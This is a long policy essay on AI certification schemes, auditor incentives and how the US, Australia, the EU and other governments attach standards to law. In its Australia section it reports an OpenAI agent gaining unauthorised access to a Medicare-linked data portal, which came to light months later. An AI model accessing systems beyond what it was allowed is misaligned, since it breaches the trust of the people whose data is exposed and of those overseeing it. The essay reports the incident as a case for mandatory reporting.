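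The latest edition of ISO's annual survey of certificates, which counts those valid on 31 December 2025, is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards surveyed. About 2.95 million are for quality, environmental management, and health and safety. The other standards, including information security, share the remaining 330,000 or so, so the AI standard can account for only a small share of the total.

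Checking a particular certificate is harder than it should be. Tesseract Academy searched the UKAS register in 2026 and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard. The international certificate database does not let anyone list the certificates a given certifier has issued. Tesseract Academy sells audits of such claims, so it benefits if buyers worry about them, but it sensibly advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the certifier's name, the date the certifier was accredited for this standard, and the statement of applicability. The statement matters because two certified firms may have left out different controls.

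### Certifying a particular system

Other schemes examine one AI system at a time. IEEE CertifAIEd assesses a product or service against criteria on transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. An assessor identifies the ethical risks the system raises, selects the criteria that apply, and examines the evidence for each. For the hiring tool, this evidence would concern the tool itself as well as the department that built it.

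*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of governing AI, including CertifAIEd, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services aimed at consumers. It rates each as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several points.

| What they rated | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of real-world impact | None | Partial | Partial |
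| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Independent assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Coverage of the system's life | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Signal to the market | None | Partial | Strong |

The ratings are judgements based on published documents, not on results from certified products. The rating of "none" for ISO/IEC 42001's market signal looks harsh when so many companies advertise the certificate. But the comparison shows what a firm gives up with each type of certificate. A management system certificate still applies when the vendor updates its tool, because it covers how the vendor handles updates. A system certificate provides more information about the tool but can go out of date with the next version.

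Even a system certificate does not guarantee equal error rates. If the criteria let the firm choose its own metric and threshold, as the bias standards do, the assessor will check the reasons for the choice and whether the system meets the threshold. A certificate would need to name the metric, the threshold, the groups, the sample size and the software version for applicants to learn anything definite from it. ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

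### When the audited firm pays

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier cannot work as its client's consultant, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays it. A certifier that fails many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. BSI itself describes the AI certification market as "becoming crowded". New York City's audit law for hiring tools has the same weakness, since employers choose and pay their bias auditors.

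The best evidence on how this affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group and left the rest under the old system.

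Under the treatment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers made surprise visits to some plants soon after an audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Many audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so dishonest individuals do not explain the results. Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

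The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. It is also uncertain how well the results would apply to AI. An engineer can check an auditor's report by measuring emissions at the chimney. A second tester could similarly check a fairness test of a hiring tool by running the tool again and comparing selection rates. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges whether a process is adequate, and no measurement can settle a disagreement between two auditors about that.

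The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, and the pollution board could fine or close a plant, so owners had a reason to clean up once auditors reported accurate readings. Under a voluntary scheme, a firm that dislikes a strict certifier can go to another or do without a certificate.

### When the worst firms want the certificate most

A voluntary certificate can mislead people even if nobody lies. In the 2000s, websites displayed privacy seals to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust by checking more than 500,000 popular sites against the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested for spyware, spam and similar abuses. SiteAdvisor's tests found 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its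 seal.

Edelman's explanation is that a seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise avoid. If the checks are weak, such sites apply more often and get in. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 sites are dishonest, and that 30% of the dishonest sites and 10% of the honest ones apply for a seal. If the issuer accepts everyone, 30 of the 120 certified sites are dishonest, or 25%, compared with 8% of the uncertified ones. If the issuer rejects nine out of ten dishonest applicants, only 3 of the 93 certified sites are dishonest, or about 3%, compared with about 11% of the uncertified ones.

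Edelman found some support for this in BBBOnLine, a rival scheme run by the Better Business Bureau. It checked applicant sites more closely, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than average. The study has limits. Certified sites tended to be larger and more commercial, which gave them more opportunity for abuse, although the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. TRUSTe mostly assessed whether a site had an acceptable privacy policy and followed it, while SiteAdvisor tested for other harms as well. A visitor who saw the seal probably would not have known what it covered, just as an applicant may not know that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the tool's decisions.

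Repeat audits are supposed to catch firms that get worse after certification, but certifiers may not carry them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the privacy certifier TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

There is no equivalent study of AI certificates. The large technology companies that hold them have reputations to protect and could probably have sold their products anyway, so they do not fit the pattern well. An unknown vendor of hiring software has more to gain from a certificate, and the applicants it screens are less likely to learn about its record elsewhere.

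### Proposed remedies

Random assignment is the most direct way to stop firms from choosing lenient auditors. It requires someone else to assign them, which in Gujarat was a project backed by the regulator. An accreditation body could do this for AI, but unless every certifier took part, those that did would lose clients to those that didn't. A large buyer might solve this by accepting certificates only from auditors the vendor had not picked. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and few people yet understand both AI and the client's business.

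Under pooled payment, firms pay a standard fee into a fund, which pays the auditor whatever the result. This removes the reward for a favourable report. But a fixed fee tempts auditors to do as little work as possible, so the repeat measurements in Gujarat were probably essential.

Liability would make auditors pay for careless work. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits, and French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to some of the women affected. The threat of such judgments should make auditors more careful, though it could also make certification expensive or drive insurers away. According to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the insurance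 it requires is meant for damage caused by failings in the organisation's management, not for product liability, so it would probably be of little use to a rejected applicant.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit report is normally confidential, and the public sees only the certificate. If firms published the metrics, limits and results by group, outsiders such as researchers and rivals could judge the audit for themselves and spot a weak test. However, Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors evidence to use against it, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids this risk. Few firms will therefore publish unless their competitors have to as well.

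*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection for lessons about AI. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI firms accountable, and that much depends on who appoints the auditors, what access they get and what happens after a bad result. Settling most of these questions requires an authority that can bind unwilling firms.

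### The 2026 case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification by comparing the AI market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for quality, so sellers have no reason to offer it. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on fairness looks no different from one that only advertises it. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with better AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

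The proposed remedy is a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible firms already collect, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits the people it affects after release. Assessors would look at the whole deployed system, including the staff who use it and how people can challenge its decisions.

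The lower tier seems feasible, but the higher ones would be difficult to design. Standards committees have not agreed on how much inequality between groups is too much, and they are unlikely to find it easier to agree on what counts as a benefit. An employer could count faster hiring as a benefit of an AI tool, while applicants might care only about whether it judged them fairly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define benefit, and concede that the metrics are immature.

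They also accept that industry could capture the certifiers. They ask for assessors without conflicts of interest, public-interest governance, open methods and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. These checks resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But they don't specify who would pay the assessors, which was the central problem in Gujarat.

They want certifiers to check whether firms meet the standards that support regulation, not to replace regulation. They point to a pilot programme that Connecticut created in June 2026, in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state defines.

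The most practical objection, in their view, is that buyers may not care enough about certification, since many choose software on price, convenience or brand. They answer that procurement rules, insurers and investors would have to make the certificate matter. Their answer is more plausible for security than for fairness, because a company that buys insecure software may lose its own data, whereas a biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants, who have no say in the purchase.

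## Why firms adopt standards that no law requires

Some standards, such as Wi-Fi, need no enforcement because a product that ignores them cannot connect. Mueller and Yoo mention that CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its graphics chips, became a standard in AI without a committee. So many developers trained models with it that for a time they could hardly do without it. But a vendor that skips a bias test can still sell its hiring tool to employers, and the applicants the tool wrongly rejects rarely learn why.

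Firms choosing among rival fairness standards could easily prefer the least demanding one, because a fairness standard mainly protects people who neither make nor buy the product. Mueller and Yoo, however, expect competition to favour good standards.

### When adoption pays

A vendor that cares only about money adopts a standard when

b + pL > c

A firm gains from adopting a voluntary standard if b + pL > c, where c is the cost of adoption, b is the direct benefit (such as extra sales), p is the chance that somebody catches a failure, and L is the loss that adoption would have avoided. Suppose that following a bias standard costs the vendor of a hiring tool $100,000 and brings in $30,000 of new business, and that a proven case of discrimination would cost it $1,000,000 in damages and lost customers. The vendor adopts the standard if p is higher than (100,000 − 30,000) / 1,000,000, or 7%.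 If it puts the chance at 2%, adoption is worth only $50,000 to it, so it doesn't adopt the standard.

These figures are illustrative and assume that following the standard always prevents the loss. If it prevents the loss half the time, p must exceed 14%.

Unlike the avoided loss, the direct benefit depends on having the certificate that customers ask for, not on how the tool performs. If the vendor can get one for $20,000 by improving its paperwork, it gains $10,000. It would spend the other $80,000 on testing and repairing the tool only if p were above 8%. Pressure from customers can therefore produce many certificates without making products much fairer, unless somebody is also likely to catch the unfair ones.

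Few managers work this out explicitly, and some adopt a standard because they think it is right. Firms do report that both laws and standards influence them. In the survey for Stanford University's AI Index 2026, about 60% of organisations named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI. A little over a third named ISO/IEC 42001, and about a third named NIST's framework. The GDPR concerns personal data, while the other two were written specifically for AI. It probably ranked well ahead of them because regulators can fine a firm up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. A third is still a large share for documents that few firms have to follow, but being influenced by a framework could mean anything from reading the summary to paying for an audit.

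### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can immediately increase the benefit of adopting a standard by refusing to buy from firms without a certificate. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of sensitive AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Public buyers can also influence firms that never sell to them. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a voluntary green building standard. Private developers in those cities also adopted the standard faster, apparently because local architects and builders had learned to work with it. A government that required bias tests for the software it buys might similarly create a supply of testers whom private firms could hire.

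Buyers ask vendors for what matters to them, which may not include fairness. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts for language models. Those terms give a vendor little reason to check whether its model ranks equally qualified men and women differently.

An insurer has a better reason than most buyers to care whether a test is reliable, because it pays when the product fails. AIUC, a start-up that launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents and insures companies that pass an audit against it. Other insurers have avoided the risk. Verisk, which drafts model policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the firm, which should make the firm more careful. If an insurer instead covers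 discrimination claims without any checks, the firm has less reason to be careful. If such a policy paid 90% of the vendor's $1,000,000 loss, p would have to exceed 70% before the vendor had a financial reason to adopt the standard.

### Courts

A firm that follows a standard can cite this in court as evidence of reasonable care. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, Fryc argues that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming legal requirements in practice.

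The rulings behind that argument give it weaker support. One, from South Carolina, concerned a child's fall at a school playground. In another, a case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida called advisory guidelines admissible but "not conclusive". None of the rulings that Fryc cites on reasonable care applied an AI standard. A lawyer can sensibly advise a client to follow the NIST framework in case a judge asks about it, but nobody yet knows how much protection doing so would give.

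Some states give standards less weight in strict liability cases, where a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Pennsylvania's courts, for example, exclude evidence of industry standards from such cases. Fryc also describes cases in which meeting industry standards did not protect a company against punitive damages, because it had resisted a safer design to save money or had known about a remaining danger and warned no one. A vendor could be in a similar position if it measured a large gap between groups, recorded it as its bias standard required, and sold the tool without telling its customers.

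A court can also find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 American case, tugboat crews without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the tugboat owners liable even though few companies supplied radios. Following an industry standard is therefore good evidence of care only if the standard is reasonable.

### Discrimination law

Settlements under existing discrimination law give some idea of L. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its lending models for unequal effects. With the same costs and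 benefits as before, a vendor would adopt the standard if p exceeded 19% for an expected loss of $365,000, or 2.8% for an expected loss of $2.5 million.

A case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications, could cost far more. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period the claim covers. In June 2025 the company announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an outside assessment against NIST's framework. It must have started on both before the ruling, but the lawsuit had been running since 2023. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have influenced Workday, although its customers would have given it a reason to want a certificate anyway.

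Most vendors have less reason to worry, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. Federal enforcement has also become less likely. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close most pending complaints based on unequal effects alone, so the main threat now comes from state officials and private lawsuits.

Testing can even increase the risk of a lawsuit, because an applicant's lawyer can demand the results. If the vendor fixes the gap it found, the results mostly help its defence. If the repair is expensive and the vendor puts it off, the vendor would have been legally safer not testing. A voluntary standard leaves vendors with this reason to avoid testing, which a law requiring everyone to test removes.

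### False claims and the threat of new rules

Consumer protection law forbids companies from lying about their products, including which standards they meet. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without supporting evidence. The company agreed to stop making such claims unless it had done competent and reliable testing, but paid no fine.

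This kind of enforcement makes false claims risky but gives firms no reason to make true ones. A vendor with a biased tool can comply by removing the claim from its website. Enforcement works better when a customer or a law also requires the firm to make a statement. California's law on frontier AI, the most powerful models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, forbids them to make materially false statements about following it, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

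Firms may also adopt a standard because they expect a law to require something similar. Let q be the chance of such a law, and R the money that early adoption would then save, including the cost of doing the same work in a hurry. The condition becomes b + pL + qR > c. If p is 2%, the vendor in the example is $50,000 short of breaking even without the qR term. If R is $200,000, a 25% chance of a law makes up the difference.

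The threat of regulation works less well on a single firm than on an industry, because one vendor's good behaviour hardly changes what a legislature does. Each firm would therefore like the others to pay for the reform that keeps regulators away. Firms can also make a law less likely by lobbying against it, which may cost less than complying with it. Promises made under threat still need to be checked. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American industrial plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely.

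### How US states use standards

State legislatures have tried several ways to give firms a reason to use standards. The table includes Colorado's 2024 law, which the state repealed before it took effect.

| State law | How the law uses standards | Whom it affects | Bearing on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Following a recognised framework can support a defence | Developers and deployers of AI | Covers intentional discrimination only |
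| California (frontier AI law) | Developers must publish whether and how they use standards | Developers of the most powerful models | Little, because it targets catastrophic risks |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Developers must describe how they handle standards | Developers of the most powerful models | Little, for the same reason |
| Montana | Deployers must consider standards in a risk policy | Operators of AI in critical infrastructure | Little, because it targets infrastructure |
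| Colorado (2024, repealed) | Deployers had to run a programme aligned with a standard, and following one also supported a defence | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Direct, because the law aimed at algorithmic discrimination |

The defence in Texas is worth little to a hiring vendor. If it prevents a single penalty of $200,000, the maximum for a violation that a firm cannot cure, the probability p would have to exceed 35% for adoption to be worth its cost. In practice p is probably tiny, because the state must prove that the firm intended to discriminate. The defence could matter more to a firm that faced penalties for many violations.

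California and New York let the developer decide whether to follow an outside standard but require it to explain its decision. A developer can lawfully publish that it follows none, though it might then have to explain this to customers and journalists. Montana's duty is narrow, and it is fairly weak because an operator can consider a standard and reject it.

Colorado's original law made the strongest use of standards. According to Fryc, it was the first in the country to require deployers to have a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Its maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, lower than in Texas, but if a court counted 100 rejected applicants as separate violations, the loss could reach $2,000,000. The vendor in the example would then adopt the standard if p exceeded 3.5%.

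Nobody found out whether this would have worked, because Colorado repealed the law less than two months before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), critics had attacked the law's broad scope, cost to business and uncertain requirements. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

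The new text covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. It drops the duty of care and, Goodwin reports, no longer requires firms to carry out impact assessments. A working group's earlier draft had already dropped the references to outside standards. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the January 2027 start date also depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then.

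The replacement no longer specifies which framework firms should follow, but it may make their failures easier to discover, which could give some firms a reason to test. It requires disclosures about adverse outcomes, including decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service. An applicant who learns that software influenced a rejection is more likely to complain, which raises p.

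Federal pressure contributed to the change in Colorado. In an executive order of December 2025, the president criticised the state's law by name and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress can override state laws in general, and it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a general AI law of its own, so firms still cannot tell which rules to prepare for.

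Other legislatures have proposed similar models. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect a developer from product liability claims if it tested its system according to "industry best practices" and sent the state a data sheet that included its red-teaming results. Under a bill in Washington state, a firm that follows the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to comply with the law, much as firms that follow harmonised standards are in the EU.

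Most of these bills do not specify which standards are acceptable, so a firm could look for the easiest framework that a court might accept. New York's Senate Bill 1169 is meant to prevent this by letting the state attorney general name acceptable alternatives to the NIST framework. That gives a public official some control over the standards' content, but the official would still have to find a bias standard with requirements worth enforcing.

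### Australia's turn to mandatory rules

Australia published AI ethics principles in 2019 and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released the standard together with a proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, so firms knew that the voluntary standard might soon become law.

The mandatory and voluntary versions each contained ten guardrails, and the first nine were almost the same. The tenth guardrail in the mandatory version required firms to prove their compliance through a conformity assessment. The voluntary version instead asked firms to consult the people affected, with attention to fairness. It therefore lacked the requirement that would have shown outsiders whether firms followed the other nine. There was reason to want such a check, because a 2024 survey for Australia's National AI Centre found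 that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, while only 29% were by the survey's measure.

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government put the mandatory guardrails on hold. In *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, Johnson (2025) described the decision as giving business what it wanted. The new National AI Plan relied on existing law, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation.

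That policy lasted less than eight months. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI". Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests* said the government expected to put them into law early in 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) calls this a shift away from the December plan. Despite their name, the rules would be technical regulations, not standards, under the World Trade Organization's definition, because Parliament would make them compulsory. The July announcement mainly concerned data centres, including their demand for power and water, and the use of Australian creative work to train AI.

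The government then had a reason to go further after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the incident until September. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

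On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies developing frontier AI in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

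The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider new criminal offences. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a suggested offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent. This would raise L sharply. It would also give technical standards a new use, because a court would need a way to judge which steps were reasonable.

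The government had announced legislation two months before it learned of the breach, so the breach does not fully explain the change of policy. But the incident shows a weakness of voluntary reporting. Reporting quickly would have embarrassed OpenAI, and no rule set a deadline. Under the proposed duty, failing to report would also have consequences.

Much less has changed for fairness, since none of the duties announced in November requires a company to compare how its system treats different groups. In July the government promised a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Either could eventually cover bias, but neither had become law by early December. Until one does, an Australian vendor of hiring software has to obey existing discrimination law but can ignore the voluntary guidance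 on testing. The government responded to a breach of one of its portals with a plan for binding rules within months, perhaps because it was the victim. Unfair rejections are less likely to make ministers act because they are spread over many people, most of whom don't know they were treated unfairly.

### Japan, the UK and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily with government policy. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance but contains no fines, so a company's main reason to follow the guidance is its reputation with the government and the public.

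In 2023, the UK asked its existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness, but gave them no legal force. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, then postponed its bill in 2025. The promised rules were aimed at a handful of developers, as in Australia, and would not have required bias testing for ordinary hiring or lending tools.

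Singapore has kept AI testing tools such as AI Verify voluntary but has made its law on fair employment stricter. Employers had long followed official guidelines on fair hiring that were not law. In January 2025 Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act, which forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as age, sex, race and disability and is due to take effect by the end of 2027. Employers will still be free to ignore AI Verify, but they will face a legal claim if their hiring decisions break the Act, whether a manager or software made those decisions.

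## How the European Union attaches standards to binding law

The European Union's AI Act gives firms a stronger reason to follow standards than voluntary schemes do. The Act imposes duties on firms that build high-risk AI systems, and a firm that follows a suitable European standard is presumed to have met them. The EU regulates toys, lifts and machinery in much the same way, under a policy dating from 1985. Legislators write general "essential requirements" into the law, and private standards bodies work out the technical detail.

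### From the Act to a harmonised standard

Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, so the vendor of the hiring tool will have to meet the Act's essential requirements. Article 10, for example, requires the vendor to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither article specifies a fairness metric or a numerical threshold.

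In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to supply this detail. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. The Commission sent them an updated request in 2025, which replaced the first. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The request covers ten areas, which JTC 21 has divided among the documents below ("prEN" marks a draft).

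| Subject in the AI Act | European standard or draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18229-2, prEN 18282 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 |

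Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, as they do at ISO. The committee can adopt international standards that fit the Act, but not all of them do. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different purpose. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings to explain the law and spot problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft the standards.

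When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body in a "public enquiry", and the national bodies vote. The Commission then assesses the finished text against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to the standard lists which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. By contrast, a firm that relies on an affirmative defence in an American state has to prove that defence.

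An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence, and the presumption does not cover requirements the standard does not address. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### When a firm ignores the standard, or no standard arrives

A provider can lawfully ignore a harmonised standard and meet the requirements in another way, but its technical documentation must then describe in detail what it did instead. The vendor of a hiring tool checks its own compliance in either case, so ignoring the standard mainly means more paperwork and a weaker position if an authority investigates.

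The choice of whether to follow harmonised standards matters more for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. The standards are still voluntary, but a provider may assess such a system itself only if it fully applies them. Otherwise it must pay a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national government has approved.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. Following these also gives a provider a presumption of conformity. They are somewhat harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

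In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning to use its power to adopt common specifications, although it was "aware and concerned" about the delays. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would let a public body make the choices that critics don't want to leave to a private committee. But the Commission would need to settle the same technical disputes, and it would have had only months to do so before the original deadline.

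### EN 18286, the first citation

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, and announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

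EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The hiring tool's vendor would need written procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing its data, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. It would also have to specify what each manager is responsible for.

The wording of the 2025 request left some doubt about the standard's legal effect. In it, the European Commission described the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But the Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently thinks one is possible. In any case, following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the hiring tool's data, accuracy or treatment of women meets Articles 10 and 15. Those articles have their own standards,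 which were not ready.

EN 18286 covers a provider's internal procedures, so CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" overstates its effect. The standard gives firms something definite to work on more than a year before the duties apply, and an authority can use it to ask for specific records. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it sets no limit on the gap between groups.

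### Late standards and the October 2025 measures

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 more than 14 months after that date, and the other standards were further behind, partly because the committee had to write most of the texts from scratch on subjects that product standards rarely cover, such as risks to fundamental rights.

Problems with the quality of the drafts also delayed the work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. The European Commission says the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how they fitted together. It considers this interim review useful because JTC 21 could fix faults that would otherwise have led to rejection at the end.

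In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

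The measures save time but reduce scrutiny. If a draft skips the formal vote, as the boards also allowed, JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose an equality body points out during the enquiry that a draft lets vendors ignore combinations of groups, such as older women. If the enquiry vote is still positive, the first version could be published with that fault and give vendors a presumption of conformity until JTC 21 finishes the second. The Commission could still refuse to cite the text or limit the citation, but then skipping the formal vote would have saved little time.

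By early December 2026, EN 18286 appeared to be the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited. The Greek standards body ELOT lists the risk management draft, prEN 18228, for comment from 7 May to 30 June (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The bias draft, prEN 18283, followed in October.

EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that speed, the Commission would cite prEN 18228 in April 2027 and prEN 18283 around September or October 2027. Skipping the formal vote could lead to earlier citations, but a negative enquiry or an objection from the Commission would delay them.

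### The postponement of the high-risk duties

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The new deadline for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that this is a 16-month extension and that requirements such as risk management and data governance still stand. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

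The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed preparation of standards as a reason for the change. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin on schedule even if the standards are late again.

Fixed dates are the better choice because the original proposal would have given any company that wanted to delay the law a reason to slow down work in JTC 21, where companies have many experts. That incentive is bad even if no company deliberately slowed the work.

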